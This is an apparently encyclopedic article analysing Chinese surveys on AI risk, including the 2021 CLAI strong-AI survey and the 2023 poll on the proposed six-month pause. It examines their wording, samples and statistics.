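# Public opinion on AI risk in China: surveys on benefits and dangers, human extinction and a pause in development

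## What the surveys ask and whom they reach

Surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence in China mostly cover everyday matters, such as whether people expect AI to make their lives easier, trust the companies that sell it, or fear for their jobs. Far fewer cover the gravest danger that researchers have raised, which is that very capable AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, a term that also covers other threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

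China and the United States arguably have more influence over how AI develops than any other countries, yet researchers know little about what people in China think of AI's dangers. Corvino and Li (2024), who surveyed students in Beijing for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, say that publicly accessible data on the subject are rare. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse 2024), a report by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, found no poll with a fully representative sample and judged the polls on the most serious risks to be not at all representative. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each question was worded and who answered it.

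### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023, shortly after the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The letter said governments should impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm.

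The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a limited pause and expressly ruled out a halt to AI development in general. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that people could keep using systems already on the market.

The letter's own page dates it 22 March, but the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), a Beijing research group that polled Chinese respondents about the letter, gives 29 March. Both dates probably have some basis, since Kahn (2023) reported the letter in *Fortune* on the morning of 29 March, when it had just over 1,100 signatories. The total later passed 31,000.

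The letter defined its threshold by a product, GPT-4, rather than by computing power or abilities. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), a survey by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, used the same threshold: respondents were asked about a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They could also choose a wider pause on all research into large AI models (general-purpose models trained on very large amounts of data), or reply that a pause would have no effect. Researchers had collected 566 answers by 4 April, within a week of the news reports.

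A year later, Corvino and Li asked students about "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide". Their question omits the earlier one's reference to GPT-4 and adds "worldwide". Someone might support a pause at a few frontier laboratories but oppose halting every large system everywhere, so the two questions do not measure quite the same thing.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

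The surveys cover four separate questions: whether AI does more good than harm, whether it could cause extinction, whether people can control it, and whether its development should pause. Commentary on public opinion often conflates them, but a person can be optimistic about AI and still fear it, or fear it without supporting a pause.

A hypothetical hospital administrator in Chengdu could answer yes to four survey questions without contradicting herself. She has seen AI shorten the wait for scan results and expects it to do more good than harm. She also thinks there is a 2% chance that some future system will kill everyone, so she answers yes when asked whether AI could cause extinction. She believes that engineers can learn to control such systems if they have time to test them, and she supports a six-month pause to give them that time.

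She answered yes to the first question because she took it to be about the most likely outcome, which is a natural way to read it, though one could argue that a 2% chance of extinction ought to outweigh any number of quick scans. Her neighbour fears extinction just as much but opposes the pause because he expects rival laboratories to cheat, so a pollster who asked only about the pause would count him as unworried.

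Real respondents also combine answers this way. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a 2021 CLAI survey in which majorities both expected an existential risk from very advanced AI and wanted people to build it.

How worried the public appears also depends on which answers a survey offers and which ones a summary reports. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a British example in which 43% thought risks and benefits were about equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. A summary that left out the 43% would mislead by suggesting a gloomy public. According to *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on AI in China, a fifth of Chinese respondents to the 2019 World Risk Poll answered "don't know" when asked about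 AI. A questionnaire without that option would have hidden their lack of an opinion by pushing them towards hope or worry.

### What "controllable" can mean

The question about control can be understood in several ways. An engineer who calls an AI system controllable usually means that the people running it can correct it or switch it off. An official may mean that the state can make AI companies obey rules. Someone thinking about the long run may mean only that humanity will avoid catastrophe, by whatever means.

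Each of these can exist without the others. A government could license every AI company in the country while no engineer could reliably correct the systems those companies build. Engineers could have full control of a system and use it, on orders, to design a pathogen. Humanity could avoid catastrophe from a technology that nobody knows how to control by not building it.

The open letter contains all three ideas. Its signatories complained that nobody, not even the makers, could reliably control the newest systems, asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", and called for regulators with authority over AI.

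Surveys in China have mostly asked about the state's power over companies. CLAI asked in 2023 whether every large AI model used in social services should have to meet a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Corvino and Li asked whether the Chinese government should regulate AI. Answering yes to either question doesn't show whether a respondent expects engineers to lose control of the AI systems themselves.

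*The Paper* (澎湃新闻), a state-backed Chinese news outlet, came closer in March 2024 when it asked whether AI's continued development might lead to loss of control (失控). But as Zhou and colleagues point out, it is unclear what the pollsters meant by the phrase. Zhou and colleagues' own summary is also unclear. They write, with a warning about the poor samples, that the Chinese public seem to find the risks of advanced AI "controllable", but they don't specify by whom.

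### Chinese terms that affect the answers

English-speaking researchers distinguish AI safety, which concerns harm that AI systems might do through accidents or misuse, from AI security, which concerns attacks on the systems. Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both, so 人工智能安全 can mean either. Where the context is unclear, Zhou and colleagues translate the phrase as "AI safety/security". A respondent who wants more 人工智能安全 might be worried about stolen data or about an AI system escaping its developers' control, but English readers of the results see only the translator's choice of word.

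"Existential risk" is usually translated into Chinese as 生存风险, literally "survival risk". Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that Chinese writers use the term mostly in translations or summaries of foreign research. Someone who first meets it in a questionnaire will probably take it literally and miss the wider sense, which includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. None of the six definitions that Zeng and Sun list for their survey explains existential risk, as they all concern kinds of intelligence. English translations can also mislead. Gittings cites a 2023 Chinese government document whose official English version calls the survival of civilisation an "existential issue", although the Chinese adjective, 现实, means only "actual" or "realistic".

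The 2021 survey was about strong AI (强人工智能), a term Zeng and Sun used for both artificial general intelligence, which can do everything that humans can, and superintelligence, which surpasses humans in all respects. A respondent who called strong AI dangerous may have had only superintelligence in mind. Some respondents argued that strong AI is impossible because machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, though the survey's definition required only intelligence.

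Corvino and Li avoided that term in their question on danger and asked how worried students were that "machines with AI" could eventually threaten the human race. Elsewhere they used 前沿人工智能, "frontier AI", because "transformative AI" has no natural literal equivalent in Chinese. The 2021 and 2024 surveys therefore asked about different machines, so a difference between their results does not necessarily mean that opinions changed.

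### Samples and the margin of error

A sample is representative if its answers reflect those of a defined population, such as all adults in China. The most dependable way to get one is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This is expensive, so many pollsters instead set quotas for age, sex or region, or weight the answers afterwards. If people under 35 are twice as common in the sample as in the country, the pollster gives each of their answers half the weight.

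Weighting corrects only for what the pollster has measured. It cannot do much about people who answered because AI already interested them.

Zeng and Sun used a convenience sample, which consists of whoever the researchers could reach or whoever chose to answer. They put their questionnaire online and shared it on the messaging app WeChat, and professional bodies helped them invite 63 distinguished experts. Nearly three in ten respondents worked in AI research or development, a far higher share than among Chinese adults as a whole.

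Corvino and Li had tighter control over who took part. They recruited through online forums open only to current students of Peking University and Tsinghua University, paid participants a few yuan, and discarded answers from outsiders. The results still leave out students who ignored the invitation, and even a flawless sample would represent only students at these two elite universities.

Many commercial polls use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys over the internet. Panels vary a good deal in quality, and most are made up of volunteers. Epoch AI (2026) polled 2,015 American adults in October 2026 using a panel whose organisers pick home addresses at random and invite the people who live there, so people cannot join on their own initiative. None of the main Chinese surveys on extinction and a pause recruited people in a comparable way.

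Non-probability sampling is also common outside China. In a database of AI opinion research from many countries, Dreksler and colleagues could classify the sampling of 112 studies. Only 18% of these used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or weights.

Press reports tend to vouch for a poll by quoting its margin of error, the range within which the true figure probably lies. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is

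margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. Suppose that 500 people in a random sample of 1,000 support a pause. Then p is 0.5, and p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. The square root of that is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031. The margin is 3.1 percentage points, so support in the population probably lies between 46.9% and 53.1%. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure.

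Smaller groups have wider margins of error. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives a margin of 6.9 percentage points for 200 people. When a survey compares professions, each group may contain only a few dozen people, which would make the margins wider still.

**The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample and does not correct for who was asked.** It gives 4.1 points for the 566 respondents to CLAI's 2023 survey, but that figure is meaningless because they were not drawn at random. A million answers collected through the same links would reduce it to 0.1 points and leave the sample just as skewed. At AAPOR's conference in May 2026, the pollster Gary Langer quoted the association's position that a margin of sampling error for a self-selected sample is misleading (Langer 2026).

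Some firms that poll volunteers report a "credibility interval" instead of a margin of error, with the same plus-or-minus sign. The interval comes from a statistical model whose assumptions are hard to check, and AAPOR's *Statement on Credibility Intervals* warns the public not to rely on it as they would on a margin of error.

### The main studies

The table lists the main surveys in China with questions on extinction, control or a pause. Larger international polls, such as those by the market research firm Ipsos, mostly cover benefits, trust and everyday worries.

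| Date | Organiser | Sample size | Kind of sample | Which of the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2021 | CLAI (Zeng and Sun) | 1,032 | Convenience: open link, WeChat, invited experts | Good or harm (open question on benefits); extinction (as "existential risk"). Also whether to develop strong AI |
| To 4 April 2023 | CLAI | 566 | Convenience: anonymous online questionnaire | Good or harm (effect on oneself and on society); pause |
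| March 2024 | *The Paper* | No figure in Zhou and colleagues | Unrepresentative: over two-thirds under 35 | Control (as "loss of control") |
| April 2024 | Corvino and Li | 1,028 | Convenience: paid student volunteers at two universities | Good or harm; extinction (as threat to the human race, and in a ranking of causes); pause |

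## The 2021 survey on whether strong AI endangers humanity and should be built

Zeng and Sun ran their survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published the results in March 2023. About two-thirds of respondents thought strong AI would put humanity's existence at risk. More than three-quarters thought people should develop it.

These majorities are so large that many respondents must have held both views. Concordia AI has concluded from this that people in China think the risk is controllable. The survey supports that conclusion much less than it first seems to.

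### Who answered

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founder of CLAI, where Sun is a research fellow. They wrote 13 questions, some open-ended, which people could answer anonymously on a phone or computer. Respondents could skip any question. The researchers collected 1,049 questionnaires and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032.

The published percentages correspond to 146 AI scholars, 152 people in AI research and development, 282 people from other natural sciences, 55 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 397 people in other professions. The researchers invited the 63 distinguished experts through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research laboratory, and three scientific societies for AI, computing and automation. Each expert held an honour from one of these bodies, such as a fellowship.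 Huang Tiejun, who then headed the academy, joined the early discussions and helped the researchers approach the other organisations.

People willing to answer 13 questions about strong AI have probably thought about it more than most, but it's unclear whether this made them more worried or more hopeful.

Zeng takes the dangers seriously. He later signed the open letter of March 2023 and told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, that a six-month pause was necessary. His survey questions are still fairly neutral, although the open-ended ones about risks and benefits presuppose that strong AI has both.

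### The answers

| View | All respondents | Honoured experts |
|---|---|---|
| People can achieve strong AI | Over 76% | 80.65% |
| People should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | About 69% | 69.35% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | About 69% | 75.81% |

The exact figures for coexistence are 68.51% and 68.99%, but Zeng and Sun's report is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which question. The difference is five people, so the inconsistency does not affect any conclusions.

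The gap between the experts and everyone else is less meaningful than it looks because so few experts answered. Their percentages are consistent with 61 or 62 answers, depending on the question. The 72.13% who saw an existential risk are 44 people out of 61, and if two of them had answered differently, the experts would have been level with the whole sample. On whether strong AI should be developed, one different answer would have closed the gap. The figures do show that the worry was not confined to people who knew little about AI, since 44 honoured scientists shared it.

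Zeng and Sun also report that respondents who didn't work in AI were more likely to see an existential risk than those who did. One possible explanation is that familiarity with the technology is reassuring. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, suggests another. Many of its respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. However, people who aren't worried have less reason to read about safety, so this doesn't prove that learning about it makes people worried.

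Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64% (35 of 55 people). Zeng and Sun think this group cares more than others about ethics and safety. That may be true, but the group is so small that support would have been 76% if seven more of the 55 had been in favor.

The share who thought strong AI achievable was close to what the computer scientist Oren Etzioni found in 2016, when he asked 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence. A quarter of them said it would never arrive. None expected it within ten years, according to Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Etzioni asked only about machines much smarter than the best human brains, while Zeng and Sun's strong AI also includes machines that only match humans, so the similar percentages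 are weaker evidence of agreement.

When Zeng and Sun asked what benefits strong AI would bring, 73.06% of respondents named some. Another 3.97% said there were none, the benefits were unclear or the harms were greater, and 22.97% left the question blank. The most common answer was that machines would raise productivity by taking over or extending human work, both mental and repetitive. The honoured experts who wanted strong AI also hoped it would prevent natural disasters, help people explore the universe and improve humanity's chances of survival.

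### How many people held both views

Zeng and Sun give a total for each question but don't say how many respondents both saw an existential risk and wanted strong AI developed. Simple arithmetic gives a minimum. If everyone answered both questions, then

minimum overlap = 68.41% + 77.13% − 100% = 45.54%

Of the 1,032 respondents, 706 saw an existential risk and 796 wanted strong AI developed. Even if all 236 who did not say they wanted it saw the risk, at least 470 people saw the risk and wanted strong AI anyway. That is at least 45.54% of the sample and two-thirds of those who saw the risk.

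The real number could be anywhere from 470 to 706. It would be about 545 if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated.

Respondents could skip questions, so the assumption that everyone answered both may be false, but this probably doesn't affect the minimum of 470. 706 out of 1,032 is 68.41%, and 796 out of 1,032 is 77.13%. Both coexistence figures also fit a base of 1,032. Zeng and Sun therefore seem to have divided by the whole sample, including anyone who left a question blank, in which case the minimum holds however many people skipped.

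The minimum overlap would be lower if each percentage were based only on the people who answered that question. For example, if a tenth of the sample skipped the question on risk and a different tenth skipped the one on development, the guaranteed overlap would fall to 31% of all respondents.

Of the 63 honoured experts, at least 44 saw an existential risk and 49 wanted strong AI developed, so by the same calculation at least 30 must have held both views.

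### Whether respondents thought the risk controllable

In October 2023, Concordia AI cited this survey as a sign that the Chinese public and AI scholars thought the risks were controllable, because they expected an existential risk but still wanted the technology developed. *The State of AI Safety in China* kept this conclusion in its 2024 edition.

The argument also depends on the premise that nobody would want to build something that could end humanity unless they believed people could control it. But people often accept dangers they can't control. A patient with a failing heart may choose an operation that could kill her because she expects to die sooner without it, even if she doesn't believe the surgeon can make it safe.

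Some respondents may have seen strong AI as a gamble of this kind. The experts' hope that it would help humanity survive suggests this, because a machine that could prevent other disasters might be worth some danger. Huang, who helped with the survey, expressed a similar mix of hope and uncertainty in 2015. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, he wrote that a machine "superbrain" could help people transcend their physical limits, but that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

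Others, like the hypothetical hospital administrator in Chengdu, may have answered yes although they thought a catastrophe unlikely. When researchers ask for probabilities instead of a yes or no, many people are optimistic but still see a small chance of disaster. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers from many countries. Good outcomes from superhuman AI seemed more likely than bad ones to 68.3% of them, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That group, about a third of everyone who answered, could have said yes to both of Zeng and Sun's questions without believing that anyone had the risk under control.

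A respondent might also want strong AI because they think somebody will build it anyway, and would prefer that it be careful scientists, or China. Zeng and Sun don't quote anyone making this argument, so there is less reason to think it was common.

Zeng and Sun asked whether people should develop strong AI, but mentioned no date or conditions. Someone who wanted to wait fifty years for better safety research would have counted as a supporter, as would someone who wanted to start a training run tomorrow. By contrast, the 2025 expert survey's question on artificial general intelligence, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), let respondents choose between never building it, building it "eventually, but not soon", building it soon but not as fast as possible, and going as fast as possible.

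The person who wants to wait comes closest to what Concordia AI has in mind, since he may believe that people can't control strong AI yet but could learn to. Some Chinese researchers were expressing similar views at the time. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Huang co-wrote, listed three sources of danger, one of which was that a machine's autonomous consciousness would be uncontrollable. It proposed defences, including strict limits on the values built into such a machine.

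The answers on coexistence give Concordia AI's reading some further support. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 381 respondents, or 37% of the sample, both saw an existential risk and said that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, so they evidently didn't regard catastrophe as certain. But people can expect harmony without expecting humans to control AI, and some respondents said that coexistence would depend mainly on how humans behaved.

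The open answers count against Concordia AI's reading. Zeng and Sun asked what risks strong AI posed, and the most common worry was that it would be uncontrollable. Respondents wrote that it might challenge humans or even destroy humanity, and some feared that machines would enslave or rule over people. Unemployment and a widening gap between rich and poor also came up often. The honoured experts mentioned that there were no trustworthy guarantees and that people could not restrain the machines' behaviour.

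Zeng and Sun write that people who supported development had these concerns too, not just the minority who opposed it. The open answers therefore make it hard to maintain that supporters generally thought the problem solved. They don't refute Concordia AI outright, because a respondent who fears that a machine may prove uncontrollable hasn't said that it will.

Respondents could support building strong AI without wanting or expecting to control it completely. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has argued that if people want machines to become intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom and initiative. There is no sign that many respondents agreed with him.

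Concordia AI's explanation is one of several that fit the results, and the survey gives no good reason to prefer it. Concordia AI's warning about unrepresentative polls is only about who answered, and its explanation would be just as uncertain with a perfectly representative sample. To test it, a pollster would have to ask people who want strong AI whether they expect humans to control it and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

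### The figure about 2120

Zeng and Sun write in their summary of findings that around 90% of participants "believe after 2120 would be even more promising" for achieving strong AI. A reader could easily misread this as meaning that nine in ten respondents expected strong AI to take at least a century.

Zeng and Sun asked when respondents expected strong AI and offered a series of dates, the last of which was "after 2120". Their figure of 89.08% is the total share of respondents who chose any of these dates, including the early ones. The most popular answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

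The 89.08% is therefore the share of people who thought strong AI would eventually arrive. Among AI scholars and developers, the share was 87.88%. The rest include those who answered that strong AI would never come, a view more common among scientists and engineers than among people in the humanities and other professions.

The figure is also about 13 points higher than the share who said that people could achieve strong AI, so some respondents must have given a date for something they had not called possible. Perhaps they took the question to mean "if it ever happens, when?"

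Zeng and Sun compare their 89.08% with Walsh's results and suggest that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI later than researchers elsewhere. Walsh asked each expert for the year by which there would be a 90% chance of a computer that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2109 among 200 AI experts and 2118 among 101 robotics experts, so half of the AI experts would have given 2109 or an earlier year. Zeng and Sun misread these medians, saying that 90% of each group put the date at around those years.

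The comparison confuses how many people hold a view with how confident each of them is. Walsh's AI experts gave a median answer of 2061 for an even chance, which isn't far from the most popular choice in China. Walsh's machine also had to be capable of fewer tasks than strong AI, which must be able to do everything that humans can.

Surveys that put the same question to people from different countries suggest the opposite. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they reported a median of 28 years for researchers with a first degree from China and 76 years for those with one from the United States. Many researchers with Asian degrees were living abroad, so the result doesn't describe scientists in China exactly. In the 2023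 round of the survey, the gap was smaller, with researchers educated in Asia expecting such machines 11 years earlier than the rest.

### How to read the answers today

Zeng and Sun see the early date of their survey as an advantage. Few people were talking about strong AI in mid-2021, so in their view the answers better reflect what respondents originally thought. This argument has some merit, since nobody could have been repeating the open letter or reacting to a conversation with ChatGPT.

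On the other hand, people often make up their minds on the spot when asked an unfamiliar question, and small differences in wording can then have large effects, even among specialists. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked other researchers about every occupation instead, which is nearly the same question, and that forecast put the even chance at 2116, almost 70 years later.

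Questions about hypothetical machines may also encourage alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have favoured an alarmist outlook because it was so speculative. The same could be true of Zeng and Sun's questionnaire, which asks whether a machine surpassing humans in all respects endangers human existence. They tried only one wording, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be.

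Opinion may have changed a great deal since 2021. In 2016, AI researchers saw an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. In 2022 their estimate was almost the same, 2060, but within a year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it became 13 years earlier, 2047. Someone who called strong AI an existential risk in 2021 but expected it in 2080 might feel quite differently, and be less keen on building it, after learning that it could arrive in ten years.

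Comparing the 2021 result with newer polls won't show whether this has happened. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how hard such comparisons are even when the wording stays the same. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The two groups differ in so many ways, and AI advanced so much between the polls, that nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from a change of opinion. Corvino and Li's students in China ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction in 2024, but the wording had changed there too, so their ranking doesn't show that the Chinese public had become less worried.

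The most durable result of the 2021 survey is that hundreds of people in China, including at least 30 honoured scientists, thought strong AI threatened humanity's existence and still wanted people to develop it. They held these views nearly two years before the open letter, so the fear was present in China before the Western warnings of 2023. The survey does not provide a usable estimate of the share of Chinese adults who hold both views now.

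## The April 2023 poll on the proposed six-month pause

CLAI polled people in China about the open letter while it was still in the news and had received 566 responses by 4 April 2023. A third of respondents wanted some kind of pause, slightly fewer opposed one, and nearly as many thought a pause would not work. Nine in ten respondents wanted compulsory rules for large AI models.

### Who answered

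Zeng and Sun wrote up the results with two colleagues, Lu Enmeng and Zhao Feifei. The results give little reason to suspect that the questionnaire favoured a pause, even though Zeng had signed the letter himself. Two-thirds of respondents did not choose a pause, and anyone who disagreed with the letter had two ways of showing it.

Respondents answered anonymously online. According to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), they came from most of China's provinces. Its report does not explain how they found the questionnaire. If CLAI relied on its own contacts, as it partly did in 2021, people interested in AI ethics were probably overrepresented.

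The respondents were familiar with large AI models. Of the 566, 92.05% had heard of them before taking part, and 85.16% had used products based on them at least occasionally. The share of users was 95.03% among people whose work involved AI, and over 77% even among those in the humanities, social sciences and psychology. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so a random sample of Chinese adults would almost certainly have included far more people who had never tried such a product.

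This makes the poll a poor guide to the Chinese public, though most respondents knew what kind of technology the letter was about. But they had had less than a week to think about the proposal, so their answers were first reactions.

### The answers on a pause

CLAI published only percentages, but each of them corresponds to a whole number of people out of 566.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
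| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research into large AI models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Against the pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not work | 29.51% | 167 |
| Unaccounted for | About 7% | 39 |

CLAI adds the first two groups together to get 33.04% in favour. This is reasonable, since the 32 people who wanted to halt all research into large models presumably also wanted to halt work on the most powerful ones. But they were asking for more than the letter did. Including them puts supporters ahead by 187 to 173, whereas counting only support for the letter's own proposal puts opponents ahead by 173 to 155.

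CLAI does not account for the other 39 people, who may have skipped the question or chosen an answer such as "don't know". They outnumbered the people who supported the wider pause, and the group was nearly three times as large as the 14-person lead that supporters held.

### The people who thought a pause would not work

The 167 doubters matter much more than the missing 39, because a person can say whether a pause would work without saying whether it would be a good thing.

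People who say that a pause would not work could still disagree about whether AI is dangerous. One engineer might be relieved if every laboratory stopped for six months, but be sure that some would carry on in secret. Another might think that fears about AI are silly and that stopping for six months would achieve nothing.

The "would not work" option also overlaps with the others. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, advises pollsters to write answers that don't overlap, so that each respondent fits only one. Someone who opposed the pause because they thought it futile could have chosen either "against" or "would not work". Zeng told Shen in May 2023 that six months would not be long enough to think through the risks and guard against them, though he thought it much better than making no preparations. A supporter who shared his doubts might have chosen either "pause"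 or "would not work".

The balance of opinion changes a great deal with the treatment of the doubters:

| Treatment of the 167 doubters | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate group | 33.0% | 30.6% |
| As opponents | 33.0% | 60.1% |
| Left out, along with the 39 missing people | 51.9% | 48.1% |

Only a third of the 566 respondents backed a pause, but they made up a narrow majority of those who took a side.

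Few people campaign for something they consider useless, so counting the doubters as opponents makes sense for predicting how many people would campaign for a pause. It is a much worse way to measure how many people are worried about AI. The first engineer is very worried, and a treaty with inspectors might win her over. If all 167 doubters were like her, 62.5% of the sample would have welcomed a pause that laboratories obeyed. That is an upper limit, and the comments discussed below show that some respondents with no faith in a pause thought the fears were baseless.

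Supporters outnumbered opponents by 14. If CLAI had made the 167 doubters choose a side, supporters would have needed 77 of them (46%) for a majority of the 527 people with a reported answer. Nobody knows whether that many would have backed the pause.

The extra option also makes this poll harder to compare with foreign ones. YouGov (2023) asked American adults on 3 April whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause, but not whether it would work. An American who thought a pause desirable but hopeless would probably have chosen support, while a Chinese respondent with the same opinion could choose a separate option. This difference would partly explain lower support in the Chinese poll, even if opinion in the two countries were identical.

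### Whether the lead for a pause means anything

Suppose, generously, that CLAI had drawn its 566 respondents at random. Supporters of either pause would still not have a meaningful lead.

The usual margin of error applies to one percentage at a time. A gap between two answers in the same poll needs a different formula, because a person who switches from one answer to the other lowers the first and raises the second. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give it for a simple random sample:

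margin for the gap = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

Here p₁ is the share in favour, 0.3304, and p₂ is the share against, 0.3057. Their sum is 0.6361. Subtracting the square of their difference (0.0247² ≈ 0.0006) leaves 0.6355. Dividing by 566 gives 0.00112, the square root of that is 0.0335, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.066.

The gap is therefore 2.5 points, give or take 6.6. In the population such a sample came from, supporters might be anywhere from 4 points behind to 9 points ahead. CLAI would have needed a random sample of about 4,000 people to distinguish a 2.5-point gap from zero.

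The other differences are also smaller than their margins of error. Opponents led supporters of the letter's own proposal by 3.2 points, with a margin of 6.3. Even the largest and smallest of the three main groups, the 33.04% for a pause and the 29.51% who thought it would not work, were only 3.5 points apart, with a margin of 6.5. The poll does not support a more precise summary than CLAI's own, which was that about 30% supported the proposal, 30% opposed it and 30% thought it would have no real effect.

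CLAI's respondents were not a random sample, so the uncertainty about Chinese opinion is larger than 6.6 points by an unknown amount.

### Differences between fields

CLAI also compared support by profession. Among those working on large AI models and other researchers in AI and machine learning, over 24% supported the pause on systems beyond GPT-4, compared with 27.39% of the whole sample, and over 27% supported a pause of either kind, compared with 33.04%. CLAI says support in these fields was "not significantly lower" than elsewhere, even though a pause would affect them most. It does not report a statistical test. People in psychology, health and biology, and the humanities and social sciences were more supportive than people in AI and computer science.

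Opposition was highest among practitioners who worked on large models, but CLAI describes the key figure, 45.71%, in two incompatible ways. It first writes that 45.71% of the people who opposed the pause were practitioners, then a paragraph later that 45.71% of practitioners opposed the pause.

If the first claim were true, nearly half of the opposition would have come from people whose own projects were at stake, and one could dismiss much of it as self-interest. The second claim could be true even if most opponents had no such projects.

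The second reading, that 45.71% is a share of the practitioners, fits the arithmetic better. Out of 173 opponents, 79 people would be 45.66% and 80 would be 46.24%. No whole number out of the 340 opponents and doubters combined gives 45.71% either. But in a group of 70, 32 people would be 45.71% and 57 would be 81.43%, the share of practitioners who supported compulsory rules. The smallest group that fits both percentages is 70 people, and the next is 140. This is an inference from rounded percentages, as CLAI's text does not give the size of the group.

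If there were indeed 70 practitioners, 32 of them opposed the pause, fewer than one in five of the 173 opponents. Among the other 496 respondents, 141 (28%) opposed it. Opposition was therefore about 17 points higher among practitioners, and in a random sample that gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it might not hold for large-model developers across China, since nobody knows how these 70 came to take part.

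Other groups seem to have been far smaller. Psychology and cognitive science had the highest share of people who expected large models to harm society, at 23.52%, or almost exactly 4 people out of 17. Health, biology and neuroscience had the highest share who expected harm to themselves, at 15.38%, which matches 2 people out of 13. Larger groups could produce the same percentages (8 out of 34, for example), but much larger ones are unlikely in a sample of this size.

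CLAI also reports that 100% of psychologists and cognitive scientists supported compulsory rules. If that means 17 people, one dissenter would have reduced the figure to 94%. CLAI concludes that people outside AI research were more concerned about AI's effects, and that AI researchers should learn from this. The pattern may well be real, since the 2021 survey found something similar, but the exact percentages for fields with so few respondents are weak evidence for it.

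### Reasons for and against

CLAI also invited comments. Judging from the summary, supporters of a pause wrote most often about safety and ethics. They worried that nobody could explain how large models work, and that people might lose control of them or misuse them. Some feared for their jobs, and others feared that machines might become conscious, enslave humanity or destroy the world. In a second group of comments, supporters argued that nobody can prepare for dangers that nobody has yet recognised. In a third, they complained that development was too fast for regulators, who lacked effective methods and a complete ethical framework.

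Supporters' reasons included fear of losing control and fear for human existence, both of which also appeared in the 2021 survey. This time respondents were writing about existing systems and their immediate successors, whereas the 2021 survey was about a hypothetical strong AI. CLAI doesn't report how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell how common the fear of extinction was among supporters.

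CLAI gives a figure for only one reason, and that figure cannot be right. It attributes to 0.15% of participants the view that large models are dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, but even one of the 566 participants would be 0.18%. The respondent who gave this reason used international rivalry as an argument for a pause, whereas writers on AI policy often use it as an argument against slowing down. CLAI's list of objections does not include a fear that China would fall behind the United States, though such a fear could lie behind the more general complaint that stopping is unrealistic.

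CLAI groups together the comments from opponents and doubters. Some wrote that large models do more good than harm. Others accepted that the models posed serious challenges but wanted development and governance to proceed together. Some thought a real halt was impossible, and one commenter called the appeal for a pause "just a show". Others thought the models were overrated. They believed that large models would not lead to real intelligence, that the state should not favour them in its investments, and that worrying about their power was pointless.

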